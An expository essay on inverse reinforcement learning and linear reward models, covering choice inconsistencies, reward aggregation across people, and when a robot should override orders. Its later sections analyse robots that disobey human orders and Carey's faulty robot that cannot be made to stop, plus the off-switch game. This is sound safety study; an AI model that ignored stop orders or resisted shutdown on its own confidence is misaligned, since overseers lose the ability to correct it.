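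If the signs are free, any two of the three orders have a common explanation. The weighting (−1, −3) explains Monday and Wednesday, (−1, −1) explains Tuesday and Wednesday, and (1, 1.75), which describes a person who likes delay and noise, explains Monday and Tuesday. No weighting explains all three. Three times Monday's difference plus twice Tuesday's plus Wednesday's is

3(2, −1) + 2(−3, 2) + (0, −1) = (0, 0).

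This sum is the zero vector, so every θ gives it a score of zero. A θ that gave each difference a positive score would also give the sum a positive score, so no such θ exists.

The general rule is Gordan's theorem. Either some θ has a positive dot product with every difference, or some weighted sum of the differences is the zero vector, where the weights are non-negative and not all zero. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) use the theorem in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* to determine when a linear reward can reproduce a set of comparisons.

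The other half of the theorem follows from a nearest-point argument. If no such sum is zero, the origin lies outside the convex hull of the differences. The vector from the origin to the nearest point of the hull is then a θ that explains every choice.

The test for a single dominated action is a special case. When a person orders *o* from a menu, the differences are φ(*o*) − φ(*a*), one for each alternative *a*. A weighted average of these is zero exactly when φ(*o*) is a weighted average of the φ(*a*). The same linear program can test choices from several menus together, with one constraint for each rejected action on each menu and one θ shared by all the constraints. If the best margin is zero, no single θ makes all the choices uniquely best.

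Inconsistencies can be hard to notice when there are many features. By Carathéodory's theorem, if a weighted sum of differences in *d* dimensions is zero, then some set of at most *d* + 1 of those differences also has a weighted sum of zero. With two features, every inconsistent record therefore contains a conflict among at most three comparisons, as in the example. With the 24 features of the helicopter operator's reward, the smallest conflict could involve 25 comparisons, and any 24 of them would look consistent.

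### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices between gambles that together violate the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Most later presentations use these amounts:

| Gamble | Probability of nothing | Probability of $1 million | Probability of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
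| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

People first choose between A and B, then between C and D. Many choose A because a guaranteed million seems better than a gamble that might pay nothing. Many of the same people choose D because its prize is five times as large as C's and the chances of winning are nearly equal.

Under expected utility theory, a gamble's value is the average of the utilities of its outcomes. That makes it a linear reward. The three probabilities are the features, and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are the weights θ. The chosen-minus-rejected differences are:

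- A − B = (−0.01, 0.11, −0.10)
- D − C = (0.01, −0.11, 0.10)

The two vectors add up to zero, so no θ explains both choices, although each can be explained on its own. If the utility of nothing is 0 and that of $5 million is 1, taking A requires the utility of $1 million to be above 10/11, or about 0.91, and taking D requires it to be below 10/11. An IRL agent with a unique best action on each menu must therefore take either A and C or B and D, so it will always differ from the person on one of the two choices.

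Assuming that the human chooses noisily does not help much here. Let *x* be θ·(A − B)/β. The probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), and the probability of choosing D is 1/(1 + e^*x*). These sum to one for any θ and β, so if the two choices are independent, the probability of making both is at most one quarter. This maximum occurs at *x* = 0, so under the maximum-likelihood estimate, the person is indifferent between the options in each pair.

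The first of these facts gives a test that doesn't require a record of each person's choices. If everyone in a group chooses noisily, the share choosing A and the share choosing D must add up to about 100%, even if each person has a different θ. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran a version with much smaller prizes for their 1979 paper on prospect theory. More than 80% of their respondents took the certain prize in one problem, and more than 80% took the gamble with the larger prize in the other, so the two shares add up to over 160%, far more than this model of error allows. The choices were hypothetical, though, and people might behave differently with real money at stake.

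A nonlinear reward can explain the Allais choices, for example by assigning 1 to gambles A and D and 0 to B and C. The difficulty comes from assuming the reward is linear in the probabilities. A designer could avoid this difficulty by adding a feature that records whether a gamble is free of risk. Only A has that feature, so the feature differences between A and B and between D and C would no longer cancel.

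### When the menu changes the choice

Even nonlinear reward functions cannot explain some patterns of choice. Suppose a person orders the robot to go down the hall rather than through the living room when the garden door is locked. The next day the door is open, and the person orders the robot to go through the living room.

| Menu | Order | Requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, living room | Hall | Reward of hall > reward of living room |
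| Hall, living room, garden | Living room | Reward of living room > reward of hall |

No formula for the rewards can meet both requirements, because a reward function that assigns each route a fixed number ranks any two routes the same way whether or not a third is available.

The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson reported a pattern of this kind, which he called the compromise effect, in a 1989 paper on how people use reasons to choose. An option tends to attract more buyers when it falls between the other options on the menu. Simonson proposed that people find a middle option easier to justify. In the example, the living room is the slower and quieter of the two options while the garden is closed. Once the garden opens, the living room falls between the other two on both time and noise.

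Experiments on this effect often compare groups of people who see different menus, so they don't show which individuals would change their minds. They can still provide evidence against fixed rewards. Suppose everyone in a group has a linear reward that penalises minutes and noise. Anyone who prefers the hall to the living room must consider a unit of noise less bad than half a minute, while anyone who prefers the garden to the hall must consider it worse than a full minute. Nobody can have both preferences, so opening the garden should draw people only from the living room and leave the hall's share unchanged. If the hall's share falls and the living room's rises, some people must have changed how they rank the hall and the living room or made errors that depend on the menu.

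The noisily rational model doesn't reproduce this pattern either. In it, the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on their own rewards, so adding the garden reduces the probabilities of the hall and the living room in the same proportion. If one person switches from the hall to the living room, the model gives the two orders a joint probability of at most one quarter. It approaches that limit only when the hall and the living room have about the same reward.

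The designer could count "living room with the garden open" and "living room with the garden closed" as different actions with separate rewards. The reward function could then reproduce the person's choice from each menu, but it would not help predict their choice from a menu they had never faced. The person may also learn something from the menu. A shopper who knows little about cameras may take the range of models in a shop as a sign of what most buyers need. The shopper could then move to the middle option because their beliefs have changed, even though their preferences have not. An agent that doesn't model those beliefs will mistake the choice for a change in preferences.

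### Which rankings can a linear reward produce?

When a person ranks several options, one reward has to explain every comparison in the ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with three options, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose single feature has values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward ranks them *c*, *b*, *a* if its weight is positive and *a*, *b*, *c* if its weight is negative. It can't produce the other four orders, which put *b* first or last. If the person only picked a favorite, a linear reward would fail to explain *b* as the unique best option, but with a ranking it also fails to explain *b* as the unique worst.

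With two features, we can count the available rankings by drawing a line for each pair of options, made up of the weightings θ at which the two options tie. Every line passes through the origin, and the ranking changes only when θ crosses a line. A menu of *m* options has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so the lines divide the plane into at most *m*(*m* − 1) sectors, each with one ranking.

| Options, with two features | Possible rankings | Rankings a linear reward can produce, at most |
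|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 90 |

If the components of θ can be positive or negative, each of the six possible rankings of the hall, the living room and the garden is produced by some θ. Adding the porch, which has a noise rating of 1.8, raises the number of possible rankings to 24. The porch lies inside the triangle formed by the other three routes, so no θ puts it first or last, which rules out 12 rankings. Each of the other 12 is produced by some θ.

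A linear reward with more features can produce more rankings. Nasipuri and colleagues show that with *d* features, linear rewards can produce every ranking of up to *d* + 1 options if the options are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). In larger sets, there are always some rankings that no linear reward on those features can produce.

### One reward for many people

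Companies that train language models often use rankings of this kind. People compare responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to give preferred responses higher scores. In many systems, the reward model first turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, then takes their weighted sum. If we treat the first step as fixed, the reward is linear in those numbers.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study such rewards in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They assume that some θ explains each person's own ranking, and ask what happens when one θ must represent everyone. They test the result against two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the reward should rank it higher. This concerns agreement among people, and is separate from whether one action Pareto-dominates another on its features. Pairwise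 majority consistency requires that if some θ produces a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, the aggregation rule should return that ranking.

Researchers usually fit θ by minimising a loss, a penalty that grows with the size of each disagreement between the reward and a person's comparison. The most common loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, the noisily rational model applied to pairs. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting with this loss, or with any of a broad family of convex losses, can violate both requirements.

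Their proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each. With specific numbers filled in, the features are:

| Response | Features | Near-copy | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (2, 1) | *a*′ | (1.99, 1) |
| *b* | (1, 1) | *b*′ | (0.99, 1) |
| *c* | (0, 0) | *c*′ | (−0.01, 0.005) |

Suppose 60% of people rank the responses *a*, *a*′, *b*, *b*′, *c*′, *c*, and the other 40% rank them *c*′, *c*, *b*′, *b*, *a*′, *a*. The weights (1, 4) produce the majority's ranking and (−1, 0) produce the minority's. (Ge and colleagues give (1, 1) for the majority, which puts *c* above *c*′. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the proof contains a wrong value of θ and that one can correct it.)

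Everyone prefers *c*′ to *c*, but the two have almost the same features, so this comparison has little effect on the loss. The large disagreements about *a*, *b* and *c* determine the fit, and with the Bradley–Terry loss they give weights of about (0.27, 0). With these weights, the reward of *c* is 0 and that of *c*′ is about −0.003, so the fitted reward reverses the unanimous preference.

The weights (1, 4) would have satisfied everyone on that pair and the majority on all the others, so the failure comes from how the method picks θ, not from the geometry. Ge and colleagues also prove that any rule that must return a linear ranking and uses only the majority's preference on each pair can violate a unanimous preference. In their proof, the majority's preferences form a ranking that no θ produces. They then describe a rule that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. For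 each position, it considers the responses that some θ could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that wins the most majority comparisons.

A majority can also have preferences that no reward function represents, even if each person's ranking is easy to explain with one. Suppose one person ranks three responses *x*, *y*, *z*, a second ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*, and a third ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. Two of the three prefer *x* to *y*, two prefer *y* to *z*, and two prefer *z* to *x*, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. A reward function would have to score *x* above *y*, *y* above *z*, and *z* above *x*, which is impossible whatever features the responses have.

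### How far is a set of rankings from linear?

The tests above say whether some θ fits every comparison, but they don't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. Nasipuri and colleagues measure the distance by adding an adjustment to the reward of each response:

reward of *c* = θ·φ(*c*) + slack of *c*.

A linear program then finds the θ and the adjustments that satisfy every unanimous preference, and as many majority preferences as possible, with the smallest total slack. The total slack is the sum of the adjustments' absolute values. The reward of a preferred response must exceed that of the other by at least a margin η, and each component of θ must lie between −1 and 1. The margin stops the rewards from all shrinking together, and the limits on θ fix the scale, as they did in the test for a single order. If the majority preferences contain cycles, the method first drops some of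 those preferences.

For the three options at 0, 1 and 2, suppose the desired order is *b*, *c*, *a*. Nasipuri and colleagues use θ = 1 and a slack of 1.001 for *b*, which gives rewards of 2.001 for *b*, 2 for *c* and 0 for *a*. The least slack that meets the margin η is 1.5η for *b*, with θ = η/2, which gives rewards of 2η, η and 0. At η = 0.001, the total slack is only 0.0015, but because this is three quarters of the highest reward, one should judge the slack relative to the margin. The same applies to the theorem that the total slack can stay below a constant for any number of responses, since the theorem requires the margin to shrink as that number grows.

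If the slack is zero, a linear reward can produce the desired comparisons by itself. It may still be able to do so when the slack is positive, since the margin may simply be too large for weights between −1 and 1.

The adjustments also provide no reward for a response that nobody has compared, because each belongs to one response. A company would have to deploy θ without them, and the θ with the least slack can be a poor choice. In an example from Nasipuri and colleagues, four options have feature values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and a person ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3. With a margin of 1, a negative weight gives the least total slack, about 3.03, but gets four of the six pairwise comparisons wrong. A positive weight gets only two wrong but needs a total slack of 4.95. Their second method also penalises comparisons that θ gets wrong without the adjustments, and it finds the positive weight.

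Both methods were tested on real rankings, in which the five people in each group ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial combined 500 groups, for a total of 2,000 statements with 768 features each.

| Method | All comparisons reversed by θ | Unanimous comparisons reversed | Other majority comparisons reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Least slack plus a penalty for errors | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |
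| Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |

On these data, a linear reward could reproduce nearly all the group preferences, and most of the reversals under the Bradley–Terry fit were avoidable. But statements were compared only within each group of four, and 768 features give a linear reward a lot of freedom to fit those comparisons. Nasipuri and colleagues also counted errors on the same comparisons they used to fit θ, so the error rates may not be as low on new statements.

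## Is the human better off when the agent departs from the choice?

An IRL agent that departs from an order can leave the person better or worse off, depending heavily on whether its model of the person is correct. Suppose for now that the model is correct, meaning that the agent has the right features, its reward class contains the true θ, and it accurately models the noise in the person's choices.

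Milli and colleagues track obedience, which is the probability that the robot carries out an order, and the autonomy advantage, which is the expected reward of the robot's action minus the expected reward of the action the human ordered. The autonomy advantage is zero whenever the robot obeys, so it can be positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys.

The robot from the earlier example gives 80% prior probability to (−1, −1) and 10% each to (−1, −3) and (−3, −1). If β = 1 and the robot acts on the posterior mean, it goes through the living room on the first errand, whichever route the person orders. People with these preferences order the living room route 51% of the time, so the robot's obedience is 51%. When they order another route, the living room route is better by 0.40 on average, so the robot's autonomy advantage is about 0.20 per errand.

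### Theorems 1 to 3

By Theorem 1, the best robot, which acts on the posterior mean, has a non-negative autonomy advantage in every round. This robot picks the action with the highest expected reward given all the orders so far. The ordered action is one of the candidates, so the robot's choice is at least as good in expectation.

"In expectation" means averaged over everyone the prior describes, so some of those people can still lose. On the first errand, someone with weights (−1, −1) gains 0.42 on average from the robot's insistence on the living room, but someone with weights (−1, −3) loses 0.72 because they usually order the garden, and that is usually the right choice for them. The average is positive only because the first kind of person is much more common.

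Theorem 2 concerns the long run. The most a robot can gain over simply obeying is the reward the human loses through mistaken orders. If the robot's estimate converges to the true θ, its autonomy advantage approaches this maximum, and its obedience approaches the probability that the human's order is optimal. To prove this, Milli and colleagues split the average into two cases. When the estimate is right, the robot takes a best action. When it is wrong, the robot can lose only a bounded amount, and the probability of this case shrinks to zero. (They require the estimate to equal θ exactly, which is more than the robot needs. An estimate close to θ gives the same action unless two actions are nearly tied.)

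The theorem covers the maximum-likelihood estimate too, provided it converges. For a person with weights (−1, −3) who faces the three original routes every day, the limits are:

| Noise in the person's choices | Limit of obedience | Limit of autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 73% | 0.28 |
| β = 10 | 41% | 1.71 |
| Completely random orders | 33% | 2.33 |

The last row shows what the person would gain from a robot that already knew θ. A robot could never learn θ from completely random orders, so it could not achieve that gain. For any finite β, it can eventually learn θ, and Milli and colleagues note that less rational people then have more to gain.

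Theorem 3 states that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human is rational, each order rules out every weighting θ under which another action would have been better. The latest ordered action is then best under all the remaining weightings, and so under their average, which is why the robot obeys.

Now suppose the robot obeys every order, so its autonomy advantage is always zero. If the prior gives some probability to the true θ, the posterior mean converges to the true θ, and by Theorem 2 the autonomy advantage approaches the human's average loss from mistakes, so that loss must be zero. This half of the proof also assumes that the human follows the same rule of choice throughout.

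### Which orders does the robot follow as it learns?

A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate starts by following any undominated order, as Theorem 4 guarantees. On the first errand, it would follow an order to take the hall, the living room or the garden. As it learns that the person's weights are (−1, −3), it eventually follows only orders for the garden. The set of orders it will follow on a menu therefore shrinks from all the undominated actions to those that are optimal under the true θ.

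The porch, with its noise rating of 1.8, is dominated, so the robot never follows an order to take it. If the features are right, such an order is always a mistake, but the robot doesn't know which other route is better. After one order for the porch, it goes through the garden. Someone with weights (−1, −3) is 1.4 better off than if the robot had obeyed, while someone with weights (−3, −1) is 2.2 worse off.

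The second kind of person orders the porch on 1.6% of days, compared with 15% for the first. If the two kinds are equally common, nine out of ten orders for the porch come from the first kind, and switching to the garden gains about 1.1 on average.

### What happened in the simulations?

Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate. They drew each component of θ from a standard normal distribution at the start of each episode and kept θ fixed. In every round they drew 10 new features for each of 10 actions from the same distribution. The simulated human was noisily rational with β = 2.

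The robot earned more than a blindly obedient one, and its advantage rose towards the maximum. Over the same period it obeyed less, until it followed only the optimal orders. When the human was less rational, the advantage ended up larger but took longer to build, because noisier orders carry less information about θ. A robot with a very unreliable owner may therefore gain little at first.

Under these settings, the best of the 10 actions is worth about 4.7 on average, and a randomly chosen action averages zero. The autonomy advantage therefore cannot average more than about 4.7, even if the human's orders are random.

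None of the disobedience in this simulation came from dominated orders. Ten randomly drawn points in ten dimensions are almost certain to be in general position, so each is a vertex of their convex hull. Each action was therefore uniquely best for some θ, and the robot disobeyed only because of what it had learned from earlier orders. The simulation supports the claim that a robot can correct occasional mistakes, but it doesn't test what happens when someone orders an action that isn't best for any θ.

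### Learning to do better than a demonstrator

A similar question arises when the agent watches someone perform a task. Abbeel and Ng's learner does nearly as well as the expert because it matches the expert's feature expectations. Syed and Schapire (2007) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that this matching also keeps the learner from doing much better than the expert.

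Their own method assumes that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. After reversing the sign of the bad ones, one can take all the weights to be non-negative and scale them to sum to one. The learner then plays a game against an opponent who picks the weights. The learner chooses a policy, the opponent chooses the weights that make this policy look worst in comparison with the expert's, and the learner tries to make the worst comparison as favourable as possible. The value of the game is

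*v*\* = max over policies π of min over weights *w* of *w*·(μ(π) − μ_E),

where μ(π) and μ_E are the feature expectations of the policy and of the expert. The learner may use a mixed policy, which draws one deterministic policy at random at the start and follows it from then on.

The value *v*\* is never negative. By the minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent chooses the weights first, and it can't be negative then because an optimal deterministic policy for those weights does at least as well as the expert. The value is positive exactly when some mixed policy beats the expert on every feature. The learner then does better than the expert whatever the true weights are.

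The algorithm approximates the learner's best policy in these steps:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations.
2. Give every feature the same weight.
3. Find the best policy for the current weights, using ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. Compute this policy's feature expectations and compare them with the expert's.
5. Lower the weight of each feature by a factor that is stronger the better the policy did on it relative to the expert, then rescale the weights to sum to one.
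6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for *T* rounds, and return a mixed policy that picks each of the *T* policies with equal probability.

Step 5 shifts weight towards the features on which the latest policy did badly, so the next policy has to attend to them.

As an example, suppose a robot can do a quick cleaning job, with features (1, 0) for speed and tidiness, or a thorough one, with features (0, 1). The person demonstrates a compromise worth (0.4, 0.4), which the half-and-half mixture of the other two dominates. There are no later effects, so the feature expectations are just the features. With *T* = 100, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

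| Round | Weights (speed, tidiness) | Best job | Compared with the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.500 | Quick (tied with thorough) | +0.6, −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.493, 0.507 | Thorough | −0.4, +0.6 |
| 3 | 0.500, 0.500 | Quick (tied with thorough) | +0.6, −0.4 |

The pattern repeats, and the final policy does each job half the time. Its average features are (0.5, 0.5), so it scores 0.1 higher than the demonstration under any permitted weights, and *v*\* = 0.1. If the person had demonstrated a job with features (0.7, 0.7), that job would have been best in the first round, the weights would have stayed equal, and the robot would have reproduced it.

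The guaranteed gain is smaller than the largest possible gain. If the person's true weights are (0.9, 0.1), the quick job is worth 0.9, the mixture 0.5 and the demonstration 0.4. The robot has improved on the demonstration without learning what the person values most.

Syed and Schapire tested the method in a simple driving simulator whose three features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They used two demonstrators to compare it with Abbeel and Ng's method. One drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions, while the other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

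| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The improvement over the fast demonstrator is more than the theory guarantees. This demonstrator already drives at top speed, so no policy could beat it if all the weight were on speed, and *v*\* is therefore zero. With the bad demonstrator, the learner's improvement came almost entirely from knowing the signs, since a version of the algorithm that was given no demonstrations also drove at medium speed without collisions.

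If the designer is unsure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Any gain on the feature is then a loss on its negative, so *v*\* is forced to zero and the learner goes back to mimicking the expert. The order for the porch led to the same difficulty. When weights can have any sign, no alternative is better than the order under every θ, so the robot can improve on the order only by using evidence about which θ the person has.

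Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take this evidence from the demonstrations. They keep a set of reward functions under which the demonstrator does well, though not necessarily best. A policy's regret under one of these functions is how far its reward falls short of the best achievable. Their method trains a policy to minimize its largest regret across the set. It outperformed standard imitation methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations, but the theory behind it requires the set to contain at least one reward function that ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one.

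### An order to stop

All these gains depend on the agent's model being right. If the model is wrong, the agent may keep overriding a good order, which could have serious consequences if the order is to stop. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether an agent's ability to ignore a shutdown command is a benefit or a flaw, citing Milli and colleagues for the first view and Ryan Carey for the second.

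Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, builds a game from the same model of a human who gives orders to a robot. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the human and the robot share a reward function that only the human knows. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one whose value depends on θ. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign in its reward function, and that robot doesn't know about the error.

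| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty robot values it | 2 | 54 |
| Stopping | 0 | 0 |

When θ = 1, the human will tell a robot that has started on the risky path to stop. A working robot can recognise this order as sensible, because stopping is then better than continuing. To the faulty robot, stopping is dominated, because neither value of θ makes it better than continuing. So by the lemma, no order can make the faulty robot stop, however often the human repeats it.

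A faulty robot and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of games, and the human loses 50 each time, which lowers her average by 2.5. She gains at most 2 in any game, so she expects to lose overall, whatever orders she gives. Carey points out that this doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct.

### Does uncertainty make an agent defer?

Carey was responding to a more hopeful result in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper considers a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's reward, but it is uncertain whether the action is worth more or less than zero, the value of switching off. A rational human allows the action only if its value isn't negative, so waiting keeps the benefit of good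 actions and avoids the harm of bad ones. Waiting therefore never lowers the expected reward, and raises it if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. The booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 in the first case, and anything from −10 to 90 in the second. Neth also points out that the assistant might mishear the owner's answer. If it confuses yes and no with probability ε, asking the owner is worth 18 − 26ε in the first case and 40.5 − 41ε in the second. The last column of the table gives the error rate at which asking stops being worthwhile.

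| Value of the booking | Book at once | Ask first, no errors | Asking is worse if errors exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

An uncertain assistant will ask even if it mishears nearly a third of the answers, but a confident one will ask only if it hears almost every answer correctly, even though it still assigns a 10% chance to its owner being better off without the booking.

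Mistakes by the human have a similar effect. Suppose the robot's beliefs about the action's value *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and let *p*(*U*) be the probability that the human allows the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot's expected gain from waiting is

σ² × (average slope of *p*) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess).

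The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the human's decision responds strongly to the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overrode it at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler's use of an off switch would reveal little about the car's driving, so the second term is larger and the car should not offer the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary human errors, and finds that the robot's decision always depends on just five statistics.

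If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot defers less in this way as it learns. Each order reduces the robot's uncertainty, which moves it from a position like the assistant's first case towards one like the second. Theorem 2 describes this decline in obedience. The human benefits if the robot's model is right, but with a wrong model the robot may become confident in a bad estimate and stop deferring when the human most needs it to.

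A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that even when the human is perfectly rational, the best robot sometimes avoids being switched off if it knows things the human doesn't. For example, if the human orders the household robot to stop because of the noise, the robot might ignore the order because it knows the baby is out for a walk. Surprisingly, allowing limited communication between the two can make the robot defer less. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL agent does shut down appropriately. Two of them are that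 the agent knows everything the human has observed and that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily.

Neth raises a further problem with the off-switch argument, which resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Agents that give special weight to the worst case or doubt their own future updating can prefer to avoid information. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a capable agent would have some reason to doubt its own.

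Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He argues that a request to stop is strong evidence that something is badly wrong, especially if the human can express how serious the danger is. An agent that receives one should assign a higher probability to a rare catastrophe, and many agents will then prefer to stop. He thinks anyone who expects an agent to resist must also defend the assumption that it is badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

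Carey's faulty robot is an example of such confusion. A request to stop can raise the probability of θ = 1, but the robot values continuing at 54 in that case, so the request strengthens its preference for continuing. Thorstad's argument therefore applies to agents whose reward class includes some θ under which stopping is best, and the dispute is partly about how likely designers are to build agents without such a θ. Carey thinks such errors are realistic because practical systems will rely on approximations and on code that may contain bugs, and an off switch is meant for cases in which other precautions have failed.

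Carey would prefer a small stopping module, simple enough to verify, that overrides the rest of the system. In his game, hard-coding the robot to obey stop orders makes the average payoff positive again. The human orders the safe action and then a stop, which yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal without giving the human a chance to stop it, it does so. Giving the robot a large reward for stopping makes the working robots stop too. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would have received by continuing succeeds if the robot gets slightly less from avoiding the button than from leaving it alone, and fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit.

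## How do missing features make a sensible choice look dominated?

Carey's faulty robot could not follow an order to stop because a programming error made stopping dominated. A missing feature is a more ordinary flaw, and it can make almost any ordered action look dominated. If a person cares about something that the agent's feature vectors leave out, their best option may look like one that nobody could prefer.

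Of the four routes, the porch was dominated when only minutes and noise mattered. But suppose the person also worries about the robot tripping with the glasses. The porch has no steps, while the other three routes have two each, so the porch is no longer dominated once steps are counted.

| Route | Minutes | Noise | Steps | Reward at θ = (−1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 4 | 2 | −7 |
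| Living room | 2 | 2 | 2 | −6 |
| Garden | 4 | 1 | 2 | −7 |
| Porch | 3 | 1.8 | 0 | **−4.8** |

The porch is now the best route by 1.2. A robot that records only minutes and noise will never take it, however often the person asks. If the robot uses the maximum-likelihood estimate with β = 1 and free signs, it still goes through the garden, and the person is 2.2 worse off than if it had obeyed.

Leaving a feature out has the same effect as fixing its weight at zero. With three features, the four routes are the corners of a pyramid with the porch at its tip. Ignoring the steps flattens the pyramid onto the plane of minutes and noise, and the tip lands inside the triangle formed by the other three corners. Dropping a feature can therefore make an undominated action dominated. The reverse can't happen, because an action with the same features as a mixture still matches that mixture after one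 feature is removed.

Two actions can also map to the same point. If the house had a second porch route that differed only in having a step, the robot could not tell the two routes apart. Neither could be uniquely best, so the robot would have to choose between them using its tie-breaking rule.

### How many actions fall inside the hull?

The effect of missing features depends on the size of the menu and the number of features that remain. A convenient test case is a random menu like those Milli and colleagues simulated, with every feature drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. If the agent sees only some of the features, the options it sees are still random points drawn this way, but in fewer dimensions.

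If there are ten actions and only one visible feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be uniquely best, so two are undominated. With nine or more visible features and random feature values, all ten are almost certain to be undominated, because the actions then form the vertices of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle or pyramid.

With two features, the hull is a polygon, which has as many edges as vertices, so we can count its edges. The segment between two of the points is an edge exactly when the other eight all lie on the same side of the line through them. Let *x* be the line's signed distance from the origin. Each of the other points lies on one side with probability Φ(*x*), the chance that a standard normal draw is below *x*, and on the other side with probability 1 − Φ(*x*). For a line through two random points, *x* is normally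 distributed with variance ½. Averaging Φ(*x*)⁸ + (1 − Φ(*x*))⁸ over that distribution gives the probability that a pair forms an edge, about 0.121. There are 45 pairs, so the average number of edges, and therefore of undominated actions, is 45 × 0.121, or about 5.5.

This is a case of a formula that the statistician Bradley Efron published in 1965. For *n* actions, as Godrèche and Luck (2024), in *On sequences of convex records in the plane*, give it, the average number of vertices is

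√(4π) × *n*(*n* − 1) × ∫ *F*(*x*)^(*n*−2) *f*(*x*)² d*x*,

where *f* is the standard normal density and *F*, the same function as Φ, is its cumulative probability. For more than two features, Kabluchko and Zaporozhets (2017), in *Absorption probabilities for Gaussian polytopes, and regular spherical simplices*, derive a formula that applies in any number of dimensions. For ten actions, the two formulas give:

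| Visible features | Undominated actions, on average | Share of actions that are dominated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 5.5 | 45% |
| 3 | 8.2 | 18% |
| 4 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 5 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 9 or more | 10 | 0% |

An agent can therefore lose five of ten features and still find that almost no actions are dominated. The share of dominated actions rises steeply only when three or fewer features remain.

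The counts don't depend on the features being independent. Godrèche and Luck note that stretching or shearing the plane carries the convex hull along with the points, so correlated normal features give the same number of vertices, as long as neither feature is an exact function of the other. The menu's size matters much more. With two normal features, a menu of 100 random actions has about 8.9 undominated ones on average, and a menu of 1,000 has about 11.5, so the agent can't reproduce the choice of nearly any action on a long menu. The count also depends on how the features are distributed. If 1,000 actions are spread evenly over a disk, about 34 are undominated.

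Adding features reverses this. Donoho and Tanner (2005) write in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* that most points end up inside the hull in the classical picture, where the number of features stays fixed while the menu grows, but that typically every point is a vertex when the menu and the number of features are both large.

If a household robot has four routes and two features, each route can be treated as a point in a plane. Finding the probability that one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three is a version of Sylvester's four-point problem, a nineteenth-century puzzle about random points. The probability is 35% if the points are normally distributed, so an arrangement like the one with the porch is not rare.

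### Simulations with the wrong features

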